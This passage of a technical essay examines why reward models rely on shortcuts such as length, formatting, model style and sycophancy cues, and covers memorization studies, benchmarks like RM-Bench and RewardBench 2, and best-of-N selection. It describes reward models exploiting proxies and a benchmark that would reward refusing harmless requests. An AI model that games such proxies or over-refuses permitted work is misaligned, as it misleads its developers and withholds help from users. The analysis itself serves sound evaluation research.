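A correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough to make a model rely on length permanently. Something else must also be true, and the most obvious possibility is that length sways the judges. If the average length difference in the example is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the length weight is 0.27 and the quality weight is 1.07 (taking $\beta = 1$). The model would then have correctly learned what the judges prefer and be wrong only about what makes a response good.

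A model can also keep relying on length when judges are impartial, if it measures quality imperfectly. If the model's quality feature has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, and length still has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the average difference in the quality feature falls to 0.48 and its average product with the length difference falls to 0.4. The length weight is then 0.26 and the quality weight 0.86. Length supplies some of the information about quality that the quality feature misses, so a model that uses length predicts the labels better than one that does not. This seems most likely on difficult questions, where a response's errors are much harder to detect than its length.

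Unfinished training is another possible cause. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks in which a true feature predicts every label, so the shortcut is unnecessary. In the first steps of training, all examples have about the same gradient weight, so the model picks up the shortcut in proportion to how often the shortcut agrees with the label. Later steps would remove it, but by then the gradients are very small, so the shortcut's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time.

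The two extreme pairs from the table show how slow this is. If there are nine pairs with differences of (2, 2) for every one with (2, −2), and judges always choose the better response, the length weight at first grows 80% as fast as the quality weight. It eventually settles near 0.55, while the quality weight keeps growing ever more slowly. The length weight is about 14% of the quality weight after 1,000 units of training time, and still about 7% after a million.

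Nagarajan and colleagues also found this effect in neural networks. They built an image dataset in which the shortcut agreed with the label exactly half the time, then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no information, and the classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible gap would be the same for both datasets. But the networks trained on the dataset with copies were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. Reward models may be particularly prone to this problem because developers usually train them with only one pass through the data.

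But longer training doesn't always solve this problem. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature matched the label perfectly, another was a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier fitted every training example, with a loss of around one billionth. After 50,000 passes, its accuracy was still below 50% on test data in which the shortcut was usually wrong.

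The scale of the features explains much of this result. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as those of the perfect feature, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut added as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. Gradient descent on such data tends toward the smallest weights that fit every example. Here, those weights used the shortcut for most examples and fit the rest through accidental patterns in the noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when there are many noise features relative to the number of examples that the shortcut gets wrong, so more data should reduce the problem.

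Explicit penalties on large weights can have a similar effect. In the example where the two terms canceled, a penalty that adds 0.1 to each feature's average squared difference gives length a weight of 0.06, against 1.06 for quality. Developers can't count on tuning the penalty to remove this small weight. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved for linear regression that the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the shortcut.

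### How far the small-margin approximation carries

The straight-line approximation to the gradient weight in Moya and colleagues' derivation is accurate to within 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1, and to within 0.12 for margins between −2 and 2. It is badly wrong at larger margins, such as 4, where the true weight is 0.018 but the line gives −0.5. Under the approximation, training on a well-fitted pair would therefore lower its margin, which the real loss never does. The formula describes early training and data with many near-ties much better than a model that has fitted most of its pairs.

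A correction for this replaces the slope of ¼ with the average slope of $\sigma$ at the trained model's margins. In a simulation where the judges responded to both kinds of features, the corrected formula matched the size of the shortcut weights, while the original formula underestimated it. The correction multiplies all the weights by the same number, so it does not affect whether the shortcut's weight is zero.

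### More data of the same kind

If reliance on a shortcut comes from the judges or from an imperfect reading of quality, collecting more pairs in the same way will not remove it. Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall on new data into two parts. One part comes from the limited sample, and their bound on it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The other comes from the change in how the shortcut relates to quality, and it does not depend on the number of pairs.

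The experiment used a small neural network and artificial data. Each response had a hidden quality value, and simulated judges chose between responses according to that value alone. Instead of the value itself, the network received ten quality features with noise as large as the variation in quality (both had a standard deviation of 1), ten spurious features that were correlated with quality, and one further shortcut that followed quality with a coefficient of 6 and noise of only 0.15. A fixed random network scrambled these features together so that the model being trained could not simply pick out the quality features.

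The researchers trained models on seven datasets, each twice the size of the last, from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. They tested each model on pairs in which the spurious features' correlation with the preferred response was reversed. Accuracy was about 25% at every dataset size. Replacing a quarter of the training pairs with ties raised accuracy to about 70% for models trained on the larger datasets, so the network was capable of learning a more accurate rule.

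The judges in this experiment were impartial, so the network probably relied on the shortcut because it indicated quality more accurately than the quality features did. If the noise in the ten quality features is independent, averaging them estimates quality with an error of about 0.32, compared with 0.025 for the shortcut. Relying on the shortcut was the best available way to predict the training labels, and a larger sample would not have changed that.

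The data also contained almost nothing to contradict the shortcut. If the shortcut's value was six times quality plus the noise, it favored the worse response in only about 0.8% of pairs, or roughly 1,000 of 128,000. Nearly all of those would be near-ties, on which the simulated judges chose almost at random. Length is a far weaker cue in the real datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, where the shorter response often won. The experiment shows that more data can fail to help, but a plateau as low as 25% is unlikely for length.

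## Which pairs reward models memorize and which they get wrong when unseen

A reward model may order a training pair correctly because it has learned something general or because it has memorized the pair. One way to tell is to train many reward models on different parts of a dataset, then compare those that trained on the pair with those that did not. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) did this for two large sets of human preferences in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* On unseen pairs, their models relied on length, compliance and the style of the AI system that wrote the response, and they had to memorize many of the pairs that went against these cues. The paper also argues that reward models memorize the wrong pairs, but the evidence for that is weaker.

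### Counterfactual memorization

Call a pair's *training score* the average probability of the correct order among reward models that trained on it, and its *held-out score* the same average among models that did not. ("Correct" here just means the order that the user gave.) The pair's *counterfactual memorization* is the difference:

$$\text{memorization} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

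Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question and prefers a one-word answer to three paragraphs. If the training score is 0.95 and the held-out score is 0.30, the memorization is the difference, 0.65. Reward models can learn this pair, but they favor the longer response when they haven't seen it. On another pair, where the user prefers a detailed answer to a vague one, the scores might be 0.97 and 0.94. The memorization is only 0.03 because the models score almost as well without having seen the pair.

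The difference alone doesn't show whether the models get a pair right. A pair with scores of 0.35 and 0.32 also has a memorization of 0.03, although the models get it wrong either way. It helps to plot the two scores against each other, as *Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023) did for five million translated sentences. One example is the English question "Is this a hunting game?" with a Dutch translation that leaves out the hunting. A translation system can memorize this omission but can't guess it from the English. Wildly wrong translations often scored low on both axes because the systems failed to learn them even after 100 passes through the data.

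For the yes-or-no question, a probability of 0.95 means a reward margin of about 2.9, and 0.30 means about −0.8. So one reward model can fit a pair fairly well while the same pair is marginal for another model whose training data lacked it. This affects searches for shortcuts that sort a model's own training pairs by reward margin.

### Two datasets and 25 subsets

The first dataset, PRISM, contains conversations that 1,396 people in 38 countries had with 21 AI models. In the first turn, each person saw up to four responses, usually from different models, and rated them from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then supplied both responses in each later turn. This gives 57,900 preference pairs, and the difference between the two ratings in each pair directly measures the strength of the preference.

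The second dataset, which Verhoeven and colleagues call COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States. In each turn, a user saw four responses from a single model and picked the best one, which gives three pairs. Nobody rated how much better the chosen response was.

For each dataset, the researchers drew 25 subsets and trained a reward model on each, starting from the small language model Llama-3.2-1B. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was held out of the other five. They held out all of a user's pairs together, so that a model could not learn the user's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out one.

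The reward models were trained for three passes through the data, although they did best on held-out pairs after one. Held-out accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. The extra passes were deliberate because the aim was to study memorization, and an ordinary reward model trained for one pass would presumably memorize less. Most pairs ended up with high scores on both axes, and few had high memorization.

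To find out what the memorized pairs had in common, the researchers annotated each response with 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They took the difference in each feature between the chosen and rejected responses, added information about users and models, and trained a small neural network to predict each pair's scores. They used Shapley values to split each prediction into contributions from individual features. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY. They also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden representation into a few readable features, to find what distinguished four regions of the map.

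### Length and compliance

On PRISM, length and complexity together shifted the predicted score by an average of 0.36 for held-out pairs but only 0.15 for training pairs (on the regression's own scale). Held-out scores were higher when the chosen response was longer or more complex. Training on the pairs reduced this difference, so memorization was highest for pairs with short chosen responses.

The autoencoder results show a similar pattern. Pairs with high training and held-out scores tended to have long, neutral chosen responses that did what the user asked. Where training scores were high but held-out scores were low, the chosen responses were brief, and some were a single word.

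The evidence for a length rule is much weaker in COMMUNITY. Length and complexity again mattered more for held-out scores, but more tokens in the chosen response went with a higher score, while more or longer sentences went with a lower one. This may be because all the responses came from one model and differed in subtler ways.

Compliance had a similar effect to length on PRISM. When only the chosen response complied with the request, held-out scores were much higher and training scores were somewhat higher. When only the chosen response contained a disclaimer or remarks about being an AI, both scores were lower, especially the held-out score. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalize to compliant responses but must memorize refusals. However, the evidence is better for disclaimers than for outright refusals, which lowered both scores but were only weakly linked to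 memorization. There were also few pairs in which only one response was a refusal: fewer than 2% in PRISM and almost none in COMMUNITY.

In both datasets, held-out scores were lower when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question. So, contrary to the usual worry about sycophancy, these reward models seem to have leaned slightly against such responses on unseen pairs, and they had to memorize the cases where users preferred them.

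### Model identity and recruitment wave

The strongest predictor of memorization on PRISM was which AI models wrote the two responses. The reward models never received this information, but they could recognize each model's style. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 AI models much as users did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. When a user preferred a response from one of the less popular models, the training score was moderately lower and the held-out score far lower.

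A popular model may be popular because it writes better answers, so some of this preference could be a response to quality. The evidence of bias comes from unseen pairs where the less popular model gave the better answer but the reward model chose the familiar style. This problem isn't limited to small reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found biases toward the styles of particular models and persistent problems with length and sycophancy.

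In COMMUNITY, where one model wrote every response, information about the user was the second most important predictor of memorization. Pairs from users with at most a secondary education had lower training scores and still lower held-out scores. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed. Unlike other users, though, nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education.

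Verhoeven and colleagues take this to mean that the reward models inferred a trait of the users from the prompts and choices and memorized it. That seems a stronger claim than the result supports. A user's trait is the same for both responses, so if it only added to each response's score, it would cancel out of the reward margin. It could still matter by changing how the model weighs the responses. But perhaps these users' choices were just harder to predict, and the models memorized the individual pairs rather than the trait.

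### Why training accuracy hides the shortcut

A reward model that scores responses by quality can have the same training accuracy as one that scores them by length and memorizes the exceptions. The classifier in Puli and colleagues' experiment similarly relied on a shortcut and fit the examples that contradicted it through accidental patterns in the noise. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows that this outcome depends on whether such noise is available.

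Without noise, a classifier can fit those examples only by putting more weight on the true feature, so it eventually generalizes well. When noise makes each example identifiable, the classifier can fit the exceptions individually, so training doesn't push it toward the true feature.

Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with a lot of data, a very small penalty on large weights and enough random features. Training accuracy approaches 100% with or without the fingerprints. On new examples, the classifier without them is almost always right, but the one with them almost always follows the shortcut.

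Preference pairs contain many details, such as names and unusual phrases, that a reward model could use to memorize individual pairs. For example, a model could train on 1,000 pairs, 900 shortcut-aligned and 100 shortcut-opposed, and rely entirely on length except for the 100 opposed pairs, which it memorizes. It would order every training pair correctly and get 90% of new pairs right if the mix stayed the same, but it would get every new shortcut-opposed pair wrong. Real reward models are less extreme, but held-out shortcut-opposed pairs are still the place to check whether a model has learned more than the shortcut and its memorized exceptions.

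A model can memorize an annotator's mistake without repeating it on unseen pairs, so high memorization does not always indicate a shortcut. As with negative margins, many highly memorized pairs that all have short chosen responses are better evidence of a shortcut than a single such pair.

### Do reward models memorize the wrong pairs?

In both datasets, preference strength predicted training scores better than held-out scores. On PRISM, it shifted the predicted training score by 0.35 on average and the predicted held-out score by 0.11. On COMMUNITY, the shifts were 0.83 and 0.38. The training score on PRISM rose steadily with preference strength, while the held-out score hardly changed except at the extremes.

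Verhoeven and colleagues call this *misallocated memorization*. They think an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious pairs and memorize the difficult ones, where people's preferences are weak or the topic is controversial. They argue that training instead lowers the loss by widening the reward margin on easy pairs, which does little to help the model on unseen pairs.

It isn't clear that a reward model should memorize pairs with weak preferences, since the ideal probability for such a pair is near 0.5 whether or not it was in the training data. Memorization makes more sense for a pair with a subtle but important difference, such as one wrong step in a proof. But people who notice the error will strongly prefer the correct proof, so this wouldn't be a pair with a weak preference.

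The training objective may also explain part of the result on PRISM. The researchers used the loss from *Llama 2* (2023), with Meta's extra term $m$ for stronger preferences:

$$-\ln \sigma(\text{reward margin} - m)$$

They set $m$ to 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, depending on which quarter of the rating differences the pair fell into. A pair with $m = 0$ and a reward margin of 2 then has the same loss as a pair with $m = 1$ and a reward margin of 3. Their probabilities without $m$, however, are 0.88 and 0.95. The objective itself could therefore raise the training scores of strong-preference pairs by several points. (Verhoeven and colleagues print $m$ with a plus sign, which would have the opposite effect, but they say that they followed Meta, which subtracted it.)

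Even without this term, training scores would tend to rise with preference strength, because a reward model gives each response only one score. Suppose a user rates four responses 90, 60, 50 and 20, and a model memorizes the ranking by scoring neighboring responses 1 apart. The probability of the correct order is then 0.73 for neighbors but 0.95 for the best response against the worst. That pair's margin is larger because it is the sum of the three smaller ones, not because the model memorized the pair separately.

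COMMUNITY is a limited check, even though the researchers did not use the extra term there, because they had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several users received. If nine users in ten prefer response A to response B, the data contain nine pairs with one label and one with the reverse. A reward model that sees the same text each time can't fit them all. The best it can do is assign probability 0.9 to the majority's order and 0.1 to the reverse. Training scores on such pairs therefore have to follow agreement among users, regardless of which pairs the model tends to memorize.

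Results from Meta also suggest that reward models can recognize strong preferences in unseen pairs. Meta tested a helpfulness reward model on held-out pairs, grouped by how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. With the ordinary loss, accuracy was 79.1% for "significantly better", 66.9% for "better", 59.8% for "slightly better" and 54.5% for "negligibly better" or unsure. Subtracting the same values of $m$ that Verhoeven and colleagues used raised the first figure to 80.4% and the last to 55.0%. Meta's models had far more data, so the flat held-out scores on PRISM may be more typical of small reward models with 63% accuracy than of reward models in general.

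Verhoeven and colleagues' figures on this point are hard to reconcile. They report that preference strength alone explains 30% of the variation in PRISM's held-out scores, close to the 36% for training scores. But the same measure gives zero for length and complexity, so it may not be reliable. A cleaner test of misallocated memorization would be to repeat the PRISM experiment without $m$ and look only at turns with two responses.

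### How noisy the estimates are

Each pair's held-out score is an average over only five models. If the probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 across models, the standard error is about 0.13 for that average and about 0.15 for the memorization estimate. A memorization estimate of 0.65 would be well above this error, but an estimate of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

Earlier work on memorization used more models. Dankers and colleagues trained 40, each on a random half of the data, and found that estimates from the first 20 correlated at 0.94 with those from the second 20. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), which adapted the measure to language models, used 400, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024).

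This noise mostly averages out in patterns across tens of thousands of pairs. It makes memorization harder to predict, but there is no obvious reason it would make short chosen responses look more memorized than long ones. A repeat of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and two hold-outs per pair produced estimates that were strongly correlated with the original ones, and the same groups of features ranked highest. This provides little evidence about models with tens of billions of parameters.

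More data would not make the associations causal. The Shapley values describe the network that predicts the scores, and a feature can contribute to its predictions just because it is correlated with something else. For example, short responses on PRISM may more often come from unpopular models. The regression includes both features but may still not separate their contributions correctly.

### The earlier map of the length rule

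In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found a similar pattern in their dataset maps. In most pairs with strongly negative margins, the chosen response was shorter. Across the whole range of margins, the share of pairs in which the chosen response was longer rose almost in proportion to the average reward margin on all three of their datasets, most cleanly on WebGPT.

The models had trained on all of these pairs but had evidently failed to memorize many of the exceptions, so the length rule was visible in the training margins. Verhoeven and colleagues' models had fitted most of their training pairs, so a map of training margins alone would have hidden many of the same errors. How much can be learned from a reward model's training pairs therefore depends on how thoroughly it has memorized them.

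Singhal and colleagues also tested whether the well-fitted pairs caused reward models to rely on length. They discarded about half of each dataset and trained new reward models on the remaining pairs, which had low average margins. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length only fell from 0.72 to 0.67. On Stack it fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy also fell, from 70% to 59.5%. They argue that reward models rely on length when they can't learn clearer features from most of the data, and that removing the easiest pairs doesn't make those features clearer.

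## Why overall accuracy misses the failure

Suppose length points to the better response in 85% of a test set's pairs and to the worse one in the other 15%. One reward model orders 95% of the shortcut-aligned pairs correctly but only 40% of the shortcut-opposed ones. A second model gets 88% and 80%. Their overall accuracies are

$$0.85 \times 95 + 0.15 \times 40 = 86.75\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.85 \times 88 + 0.15 \times 80 = 86.8\%.$$

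The first model does worse than guessing on pairs where the shorter response is better, while the second does almost as well on those pairs as on the rest. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of each model's accuracy is about one percentage point, so a difference of 0.05 points is too small to detect.

The opposed pairs have so little weight that a 7-point loss on the aligned pairs cancels a 40-point gain on the opposed ones. A model with 86.75% overall accuracy could have anywhere from 12% to 100% accuracy on the opposed pairs. Overall accuracy can also rank the wrong model first. If the first model improved to 97% on the aligned pairs and stayed at 40% on the opposed ones, its overall accuracy would be 1.65 points higher than the other model's, and a developer choosing by overall accuracy would pick it.

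### Test pairs with the same shortcuts as the training pairs

Developers often test a reward model on a random sample of pairs held out from its own dataset. These pairs have the same mix of aligned and opposed cases as the training pairs. The same raters also labeled them, so the test counts the raters' mistakes as correct.

An extreme case comes from Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a popular public dataset. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in every pair from one source, the rejected response contains a stray formatting marker that opens a chat turn, and the chosen response does not. This source supplies about 30% of the dataset, mostly mathematics and code. A reward model that preferred the response without the marker and picked at random in all other pairs would get 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65% of a random test split right. The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained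 on WebGPT, which had at least learned to use response length, reached only 61.5% on its own data.

A real reward model would also learn features other than the marker. If it used the marker to order the marked pairs and ordered 80% of the remaining pairs correctly, it would score 86% on the test split. But its accuracy on mathematics without the marker could be much lower, because gradient starvation would limit what it learned from the marked pairs.

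Chen and colleagues dropped the whole source and kept 54,146 pairs from what they label version 0.2 of the Skywork dataset. The artifact therefore affects that version; they don't discuss version 0.1. Wang and colleagues trained the baseline reward model in *Patterning in Practice* on the unmodified version 0.2, so that model could also have learned to use the marker.

### Small errors, large errors and disputed labels

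Accuracy also ignores the size of errors. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A third answer, which repeats the wrong one and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

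The pair of the first two answers counts as a full success for the reward model, although their rewards differ by only 0.01 and people who know the physics would strongly prefer the correct answer. Any small change in wording could reverse the order.

Disagreement among judges makes accuracy harder to interpret because it lowers the best possible score by an unknown amount. Suppose 95 judges in 100 would agree on half the pairs in a test set, and only 60 in 100 on the other half. If each label comes from one judge, even a perfect model of the majority's preferences will match only 77.5% of the labels. Suppose also that 10% of the pairs are shortcut-opposed and a model gets 40% of those right instead of 77.5%. Its overall accuracy drops by less than 4 points. A developer who doesn't know the best possible score could easily attribute the drop to a slightly more contentious set of questions.

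### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

RM-Bench avoids the ceiling problem by using responses whose correctness can be checked. It has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For general knowledge, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question and then insert factual errors into its answer, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one answer that matched the known solution or passed the tests, and one that did not.

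Older benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so recognizing the stronger model's style could help a reward model choose correctly. That strategy can't succeed here because the same AI model wrote both responses. The exception is prompts that an assistant should refuse, where an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers.

GPT-4o then rewrote every response to produce three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The second version keeps the detail but removes the formatting, and the third is a concise summary. Pairing each style of the correct response with each style of the incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt:

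| Correct response | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model that ignored content and always picked the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal (by guessing) and 0% on Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing on every pair. With equal numbers of Easy and Hard pairs, the style shortcut therefore doesn't raise the overall score, whereas it does in the test set with 85% aligned pairs. But the average still can't show how much a model relies on style, because losses on Hard can cancel gains on Easy.

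The styles differ most in length on the general-knowledge questions, where correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in the most elaborate one. In code, the averages are 503 and 664. Answers in the Normal pairs also differ in length. Among the detailed general-knowledge answers, incorrect ones average about 16% longer than correct ones in the same style, so a preference for longer answers would lower Normal accuracy there too.

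### Models with similar averages and different failures

The best-known earlier benchmark is *RewardBench* (2024), which consists of prompts with chosen and rejected responses in chat, reasoning and safety. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% on it. It also had the highest overall score in Liu and colleagues' evaluation of nearly 40 reward models, but got only 46.6% of the Hard pairs right, including 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. When a reward model doesn't detect the mistake that separates two solutions, its preference depends mostly on their style.

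Reward models built on newer base models still have the problem. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Qwen3 language models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on a recent human preference dataset. The table compares them with some of the older models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench overall | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
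| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 69.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary loss | 83.2 | 69.0 | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary loss | 86.9 | 72.2 | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | – | 64.9 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | – | 64.8 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The last two rows are a real example of the opening arithmetic, with overall scores 0.1 points apart and Hard scores 35 points apart. Hard accuracy isn't enough by itself either. SOLAR does better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, so it seems to favor plainer responses, which is the opposite shortcut. A reward model that judged only correctness would score similarly on all three splits, and if it judged correctness well, all three scores would be high.

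The same trade-off can occur between two versions of one model. Wang and colleagues' baseline scored 66.9% overall and 42.4% on Hard. After they retrained it with different weights on its training pairs, it scored 66.4% overall and 56.6% on Hard. Judged by overall accuracy alone, the retraining made the model slightly worse. Accuracy on Easy did fall, from 87.6% to 73.6%, but the gap between the two splits narrowed from 45.2 to 17.0 percentage points.

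Some recent reward models do much better. Wang and colleagues report that the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained on 26 million curated pairs, has state-of-the-art resistance to length and formatting bias on RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues trained models that write out an evaluation before choosing a response. Their best model scored 83.9% on RM-Bench overall, against 70.9% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a conventional reward model. On RewardBench, the conventional model scored higher, with 95.1% against 90.9%. A developer choosing between the two by RewardBench scores alone would have picked the model that scored 13 points lower on RM-Bench.

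### RewardBench 2 and the cues in a new benchmark

One response to these problems is to write a harder test. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked AI systems. The benchmark's creators checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common language-model tests. Older benchmarks had often reused prompts from such tests, so a reward model might do well because its base model had already seen the questions.

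Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score one correct response above three incorrect ones. If a model did this for each incorrect response 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get only 73% of the prompts right.

The Ties subset has 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. Its result also depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. A model that ranks "red" and "green" above every wrong answer can still lose points if it scores "red" far above "green". Ordinary accuracy measures would not penalize this gap, because neither order of the two answers is wrong.

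A benchmark with new prompts can still contain shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface patterns that predict which responses are correct. They had a language model propose patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for more than 300 words. They kept those significantly associated with chosen or rejected responses and checked that the association held in a second part of the data.

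They measured the strength of each pattern by its *odds ratio*. For a pattern that predicts rejection, this is the odds that a response with the pattern is rejected, divided by the odds for a response without it. In the Focus subset, which tests whether answers stay on topic, responses over 300 words had an odds ratio of 6.4 for rejection. In Math, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for being chosen. In Factuality, Markdown headings also predicted a correct response, but less strongly. In Ties, responses much longer than the prompt were more often wrong. Only the subset on following precise instructions had no significant pattern among the 95 candidates.

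Length is a strong cue in Focus. The reported odds ratio, combined with the 82% rejection rate for responses over 300 words, implies that responses of 300 words or fewer were chosen nearly 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The 82% figure alone understates the cue because it is only a little above the 75% expected when three out of four responses are wrong. A model that favors long answers would do badly on Focus, and one that favors short answers would score higher than it should.

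In Safety, apologetic language had an odds ratio of 25.5 for being chosen. This may not be a shortcut, since declining is often what makes a response to a harmful request better. But every Safety item sets one response that declines against three that comply, so a reward model that favored every refusal, even of harmless requests, would score very well. RM-Bench would detect this bias because it includes 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

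Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns, so their results show what a model could exploit, but not whether any model does. When they applied the same search to a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the pattern with the highest odds ratio had no detectable effect on either of the two classifiers they tested.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

A common use of a reward model is *best-of-N sampling*, in which the assistant writes several answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. A simple example shows how to calculate how much a shortcut lowers the quality of the chosen answer. Model B, which scores 0.3 × quality + 0.8 × length, picks the best of 16 answers. We assume that quality and length are independent and normally distributed across answers, and that length has a standard deviation of 1.

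The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If $s$ is the standard deviation of quality, the reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(0.3s)^2 + 0.8^2}$, and the selected answer is better than an average one by

$$1.77 \times \frac{0.3\,s^2}{\sqrt{(0.3s)^2 + 0.8^2}}.$$

Its length exceeds the average by the same expression with 0.8 in place of $0.3s^2$. Model A, which scores only quality, gains $1.77s$ in quality and nothing in length.

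| Spread of quality | Pairs Model B orders correctly | Quality gain, Model A | Quality gain, Model B | Length gain, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 1.7 |

Model B is the same in both rows. It still achieves 60% of the possible gain when the answers differ widely in quality, but only 18% when they are all about equally good. In the second case, choosing answers with Model B increases length over ten times as much as it increases quality.

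The second row is probably closer to how people use reward models. Sixteen answers from one assistant to the same prompt tend to be closer in quality than benchmark answers drawn from both strong and weak systems. A developer might measure Model B at 70% accuracy on benchmark pairs and then use it to choose among near-ties, where it is 56% accurate and will mostly select longer answers.

Assuming that length is independent of quality understates how well Model B would do in practice, because longer answers are often better and a model that picks them would pick some quality too. This doesn't apply when the extra length is padding.

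### Does higher accuracy produce a better assistant?

For best-of-N sampling, benchmark accuracy predicts at least large differences between reward models well. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to select among 16 answers on seven tests, mostly in mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. A reward model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average result on these tests. Across such a wide range of models, though, the correlation can be high even if the benchmark poorly predicts which of two good models will do better. Most of these tests also check for a correct answer, so selecting an unnecessarily long one would not lower the score.

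The relationship is much weaker in reinforcement learning. The same researchers trained an assistant with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Low-scoring reward models produced worse assistants, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the assistant or had learned from a different kind of prompt. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy a top model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

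Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and how well assistants performed after PPO, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. For the RM-Bench scores, they used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety and Normal accuracy for code. This is some evidence that style-controlled scores better predict performance after training, but the comparison covers only four reward models and neither correlation is statistically significant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and performance after training among the top reward models of the time.

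*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why accuracy predicts so poorly. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for the assistant's current answers, and the increase is larger for answers the assistant already writes often. Overrating an answer therefore does little harm if the answer still scores below average or if the assistant almost never writes it.

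Some reward-model errors even help training. Suppose the best answer to a prompt is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1, and the assistant writes the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training on these true values first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, training goes directly to the best one. Yet every pair in which a bad answer scores higher than the mediocre one would count against the reward model's accuracy.

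Shang and colleagues used this to adjust accuracy so that a misordered pair does not count as an error if the rejected response scores below the average reward of the assistant's own answers to the prompt. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured how well each version of accuracy correlated with the assistant's improvement. The adjusted version usually did better than plain accuracy, but all the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative. They judged improvement mainly with another reward model, which might share some of the same shortcuts, though they saw similar trends when a GPT model was the judge.

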